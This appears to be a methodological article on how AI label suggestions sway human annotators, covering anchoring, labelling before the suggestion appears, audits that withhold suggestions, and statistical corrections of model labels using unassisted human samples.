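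A likely explanation is that annotators shown evidence still have to decide for themselves whether a quotation supports the sentence. The AI's reasoning already includes that decision, so an annotator who wants to disagree has to find the flaw in the reasoning. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. Checking an argument about a factual claim can take as much searching as starting from scratch. Confidence scores may mislead people for a different reason. Participants could read the score as the chance that the AI was right, and even a low score of 60% favours the AI's label over the opposite one.

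The experiment doesn't establish that reasoning and confidence scores do more harm than a label alone. People who saw only the AI's label also did worse when the label was wrong, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

Research on other tasks supports the warning about reasoning. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. Wrong suggestions still misled people in every format. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased people's reliance on an AI, mostly when it was wrong, and left their accuracy about the same.

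Evidence doesn't save time, though. All nine kinds of assistance slowed people down, and search results and evidence were among the slowest.

### Why the benefit disappeared with practice

Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence to take majority votes with evidence, so they ran another round open to all previous participants. The majority was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Combining these majority votes with the AI's labels for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the best in the study.

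The comparison with 89.3% for unassisted people is not quite fair, because those votes came from the first round, when people had less practice. A later round tested experienced people with and without assistance at the same time.

| Who labelled the difficult sentences | Earlier rounds | Later round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unassisted people | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| People with search results and evidence | 91.3% | 90.5% |
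| People with the AI's full output | Not tested | 88.9% |

The advantage of evidence had shrunk from 2 points to 0.2, which could easily be chance. The full output, including labels and confidence scores, now reduced the accuracy of individual ratings on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Over the same period, unassisted accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, perhaps partly because better raters were more likely to return. Raters who have learned to search well can probably find the useful quotations themselves, so the AI's selection adds little, while its wrong conclusions can still mislead them. A team that tests its assistant on beginners therefore needs to test it again once those raters have gained experience.

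### Evidence and confidence in subjective tasks

In her 2024 talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers, one of the lead researchers, said the team chose fact-checking partly because the truth is "arguably more objective" there than in judgements of preference or quality. This limits how much of the method transfers to labelling hate speech.

Evidence can settle the factual part of a subjective question. For the busload post, a local news report could show whether the passengers were asylum seekers or football supporters, which would resolve any disagreement about who "them" refers to. Annotators would still have to judge whether the remark demeans the passengers. The choice of evidence can also bias that judgement. An article about attacks on asylum seekers might lead to more "hateful" labels than one about pressure on local housing, and there would be no gold label to check the labels against.

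Routing by confidence works less well for subjective tasks. In the DeepMind study, confidence meant how consistently the AI repeated its answer, which predicted accuracy well for factual questions. On a contested post, a model can be consistent because it reflects only one group's view. Suppose 60% of Black annotators and 20% of white annotators find a post offensive, and a model answers "not offensive" in 49 of 50 attempts. Its confidence would be 0.98, so the post would not be sent to a human annotator.

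Nakamura and colleagues found that models and people tend to disagree about the same texts, so low model confidence would still pick out some contested posts. It would miss the contested posts that the model labels confidently. To find those, a team could send people a random sample of the posts that the model is confident about.

### Labelling before the suggestion appears

A team that wants annotators to see AI suggestions can hide each one until the annotator has answered. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start. The other eight gave their own answers first, then saw the flags and could revise.

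Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered first. That gap is only weak evidence because so few people took part. A sharper test looked at the threshold for showing a flag, which was an AI estimate of 60%. At that threshold, the chance that a radiologist would report the finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the group that saw flags immediately and by 11 points in the group that answered first.

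Answering before seeing the AI's answers took almost no extra time on average (191 seconds per image, against 189), although the groups were too small to rule out a difference. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. Their judgement stayed independent, but they made little use of the AI, which was right on 94% of findings, compared with 91% and 90% for the two groups.

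In an experiment by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people judged the guilt of three defendants from witness statements, with assessments from a fictitious AI. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards.

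But the people who had judged first then saw the AI's assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% of them then gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who saw the AI first. Few accepted the AI's wrong assessment outright, but as many chose a "medium" probability of guilt as gave the right answer. The benefit was in the first answer, so a team needs to store it and not overwrite it with the revised one.

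Annotators who label first also lose the AI's help when it is correct. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of people who had seen its assessments judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not.

Other findings are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people most when they came first, and often changed nothing when people had already read the reviews. *AI Watchdog* describes asking for a judgement first as one of several techniques that make people think before accepting an AI's advice. In one-off decisions, these techniques reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people in which three such techniques did not reduce the AI's influence on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

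Suggestions that an annotator saw on earlier items may still influence their stored first answer, as the drift in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment showed.

Duolingo used this order in *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), where annotators decided what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. Annotators judged each sentence before anyone considered the model's answer. A senior expert then reviewed some of the disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Gao and colleagues chose this design to avoid anchoring but did not measure whether it worked. The model still influenced annotation indirectly, because experts had used its analysis of earlier labels to write the guidelines.

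### Competing suggestions and warnings

Showing annotators two opposing suggestions should avoid pushing them all towards the same label. In the DeepMind study, this prevented over-reliance, but apparently because the suggestions had little effect. They contained twice as much text as any other form of assistance, and people may have ignored them.

A shorter form of assistance worked better in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On questions where the model was unsure, seeing its two most likely answers with brief explanations raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%. But the second answer did little to help people catch the model's errors.

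In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), participants wrote a note to add context to a social media post, then read an AI's argument against their note and revised it. In a separate experiment, 1,354 people evaluated notes from before and after revision, and the paper reports that the feedback improved the notes. Better notes don't necessarily reflect more independent judgement, though. An AI that always argues against the annotator could make opinions more alike by moving people on both sides towards the middle.

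Warnings take almost no effort to add, but there is little evidence that they work by themselves. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, had six analysts label the topics in school improvement plans. In one condition, they saw a model's labels and were explicitly told to be sceptical because of anchoring.

| Condition | Agreement with the AI | Agreement between analysts (kappa) |
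| --- | --- | --- |
| No suggestions | 54.6% | 0.57 |
| Suggestions | 73.4% | 0.71 |
| Suggestions with a warning | 71.4% | 0.69 |

The warning removed only 2 of the 19 points that the suggestions had added. Six people are too few to show that warnings never help, but people also over-relied on the DeepMind assistant despite its several warnings that it could be misleading. Requiring corrections and offering bonuses did little to improve accuracy in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues.

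### Varied annotators and individual labels

A varied pool of annotators helps when the labels are meant to represent a population. *Whose truth is it anyway* reports experiments in the Netherlands and the United States in which annotators' ideology and political knowledge affected how they labelled political stances.

Choosing a varied group of annotators doesn't make their judgements independent of a suggestion they all see. It may help if some of them are harder to sway. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that experts or members of the community being studied might reject a model's interpretation more confidently than crowdworkers would, but they did not test this.

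Recruitment is the main cost. It takes about 96 people from a group to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, what share of that group finds one post hateful. If the group makes up a tenth of the available annotators, recruiting at random would take about 960 people, so setting a quota for each group is much cheaper.

Keeping every individual label takes very little extra work and prevents a majority vote from erasing a minority's judgement. For assisted annotation, the team should also record the AI output each annotator saw, which model produced it, and the annotator's answers before and after seeing it. Linking labels to annotators' ethnicity, religion or politics is useful for analysis but creates a privacy risk, so the team needs consent and secure storage.

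### Auditing the effect of suggestions

A team can measure how much its suggestions influence annotators by withholding some suggestions at random. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* offers a small-scale model. Its 18 annotators labelled ambiguous video clips with and without pre-annotations, while the software recorded the suggestions and the annotators' labels, edits and timing. The study measured disagreement about when an event starts and ends separately from disagreement about what to call it. This matters because a suggestion might usefully make the timings more consistent while also suppressing real differences of interpretation.

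For 2,000 posts that annotators will label as hateful or not hateful, an audit could work like this:

1. Choose 400 posts at random to label without suggestions, drawing a fifth of the posts from each dialect or targeted group.
2. Run the model on all 2,000 posts, but hide its labels for those 400.
3. Mix the two kinds of post together, and have a few annotators work without suggestions throughout.
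4. Compare the share of "hateful" labels with and without suggestions, for each group of annotators and each group that the posts target.
5. Compare how often annotators agree with the model when they can and can't see its label.
6. Use only unassisted labels to score models, since assisted labels would make the evaluation circular.

The hidden labels make the fifth step possible. Annotators might agree with the model on 82% of the posts where they see its label simply because both are usually right. But if they agree on only 70% of the posts where the label is hidden, showing it has raised agreement by about 12 points.

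The team can check whether suggestions have a lasting influence by keeping some annotators who never see them. If these annotators and the others labelled alike before the project began but label the 400 posts differently, the suggestions may have changed how people label even when no suggestion is shown. In that case, the team should score models only on labels from the annotators who never saw suggestions.

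The audit needs enough posts to detect a shift in each group. Suppose people flag 18% of posts without suggestions and 24% with them. With one label per post, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so the audit would detect it. For a group that accounts for a fifth of the posts, the margin is about 9.6 points, so the team could mistake the same shift for chance. The team would have to withhold suggestions on more of that group's posts or collect more labels per post.

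On an objective task, the team can also check the labels against verified answers to see whether suggestions help.

### Correcting model labels with a human sample

Unassisted labels can also correct the results when a model labels a large collection alone. The simplest correction adds the average difference between people and the model in a random sample to the model's overall result:

corrected share = model's share for all posts + (human share − model's share) in the sample

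Suppose a model flags 20% of 10,000 posts. People label a random 500 of the 10,000 and flag 14%, while the model flags 19% of the same 500. The corrected estimate of the flagged share across all the posts is 20% + (14% − 19%) = 15%.

The model's labels can make the estimate more precise than the human labels alone. If people and the model disagree on 9% of the sample, the margin of error is about 2.6 points, compared with 3.0 points for the 500 human labels by themselves. If they disagree on 15%, the margin grows to about 3.4 points, and the simple correction is worse than ignoring the model. (More advanced versions avoid this by giving unreliable model labels less weight.)

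The sample of posts that people label has to be random, or the team has to adjust for how it chose them. If people label only the posts that the model is unsure about, the team can't tell from their labels how often the model is wrong when it is confident.

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) used a correction of this kind to study solidarity with migrants, which people define in different ways. The best models matched human labels about as well as people matched each other, but the models' uncorrected labels overstated how often solidarity was based on belonging to the same group. After correction, compassion was the most common basis, as it was in the human labels. The correction brings the results closer to the annotators' reading of the speeches, but that reading is itself open to dispute.

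Correcting for errors in model labels may not be worthwhile if a team can afford plenty of human labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* estimated that uncorrected model labels carried a 31% to 50% risk of a wrong statistical conclusion, depending on the model. Using 1,000 human labels and no model reduced the risk to about 20%, which was better on average than any correction. Corrections that led to fewer false discoveries also missed more real effects, and vice versa. Model labels were most useful when researchers had very few human ones.

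### Separate estimates for separate groups

A standard correction produces one figure, as if everyone shared the same view. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, instead estimate an average for each group of annotators, such as people under 35 and people over 50. Their method has four steps:

1. A model labels every text, and a small random sample of annotators label some of them.
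2. A second program learns which kinds of annotator the first model predicts badly.
3. The team collects more labels from those kinds of annotator, and updates the program after each batch.
4. The team corrects the model's average for each group, dividing every difference between a person and the model by the chance of sampling that person's label.

In the last step, dividing by the chance of selection stops the extra sampling from distorting the results. A label with a 20% chance of selection counts five times, and one with a 50% chance counts twice.

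Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on ratings of offensiveness and politeness, using GPT-5.2 for the main results. For offensiveness, 95.0% of the method's confidence intervals contained the right group average, compared with between 12% and 53% for GPT-5.2 without correction. Asking the model to answer as a member of each group gave only 13%.

Targeting the groups that the model predicts badly was less clearly useful. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

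| Task and group | Correction with random sampling | Correction with targeted sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politeness, people over 50 | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Politeness, all age groups | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Offensiveness, people over 50 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Offensiveness, all age groups | 3.9 | 6.0 |

The estimates improved for people over 50, whom the model predicted worst, but became less accurate on average across age groups. Mehrotra and colleagues intended this kind of trade-off, and it may suit a team mainly concerned about one poorly represented group. Most of the benefit over uncorrected labels comes from having a human sample at all.

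### Why the human sample must be unassisted

All these corrections depend on the difference between human labels and the model's labels. If annotators see the model's labels first, that difference shrinks, which makes the correction smaller.

In the example above, unassisted people flagged 5 points fewer posts than the model did, which gave a corrected share of 15%. If annotators had seen the model's labels on the 500 sampled posts and adopted half of those they would otherwise have disagreed with, the difference would have fallen to 2.5 points and the corrected share would have been 17.5%.

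The margin of error would also fall, from 2.6 points to about 1.8, because people and the model would disagree less often. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 15.7% to 19.3%, which excludes the 15% estimated from unassisted labels. If annotators accepted every suggestion, the correction would be zero, and the method would return the model's own 20% with no apparent error. Collecting more assisted labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.
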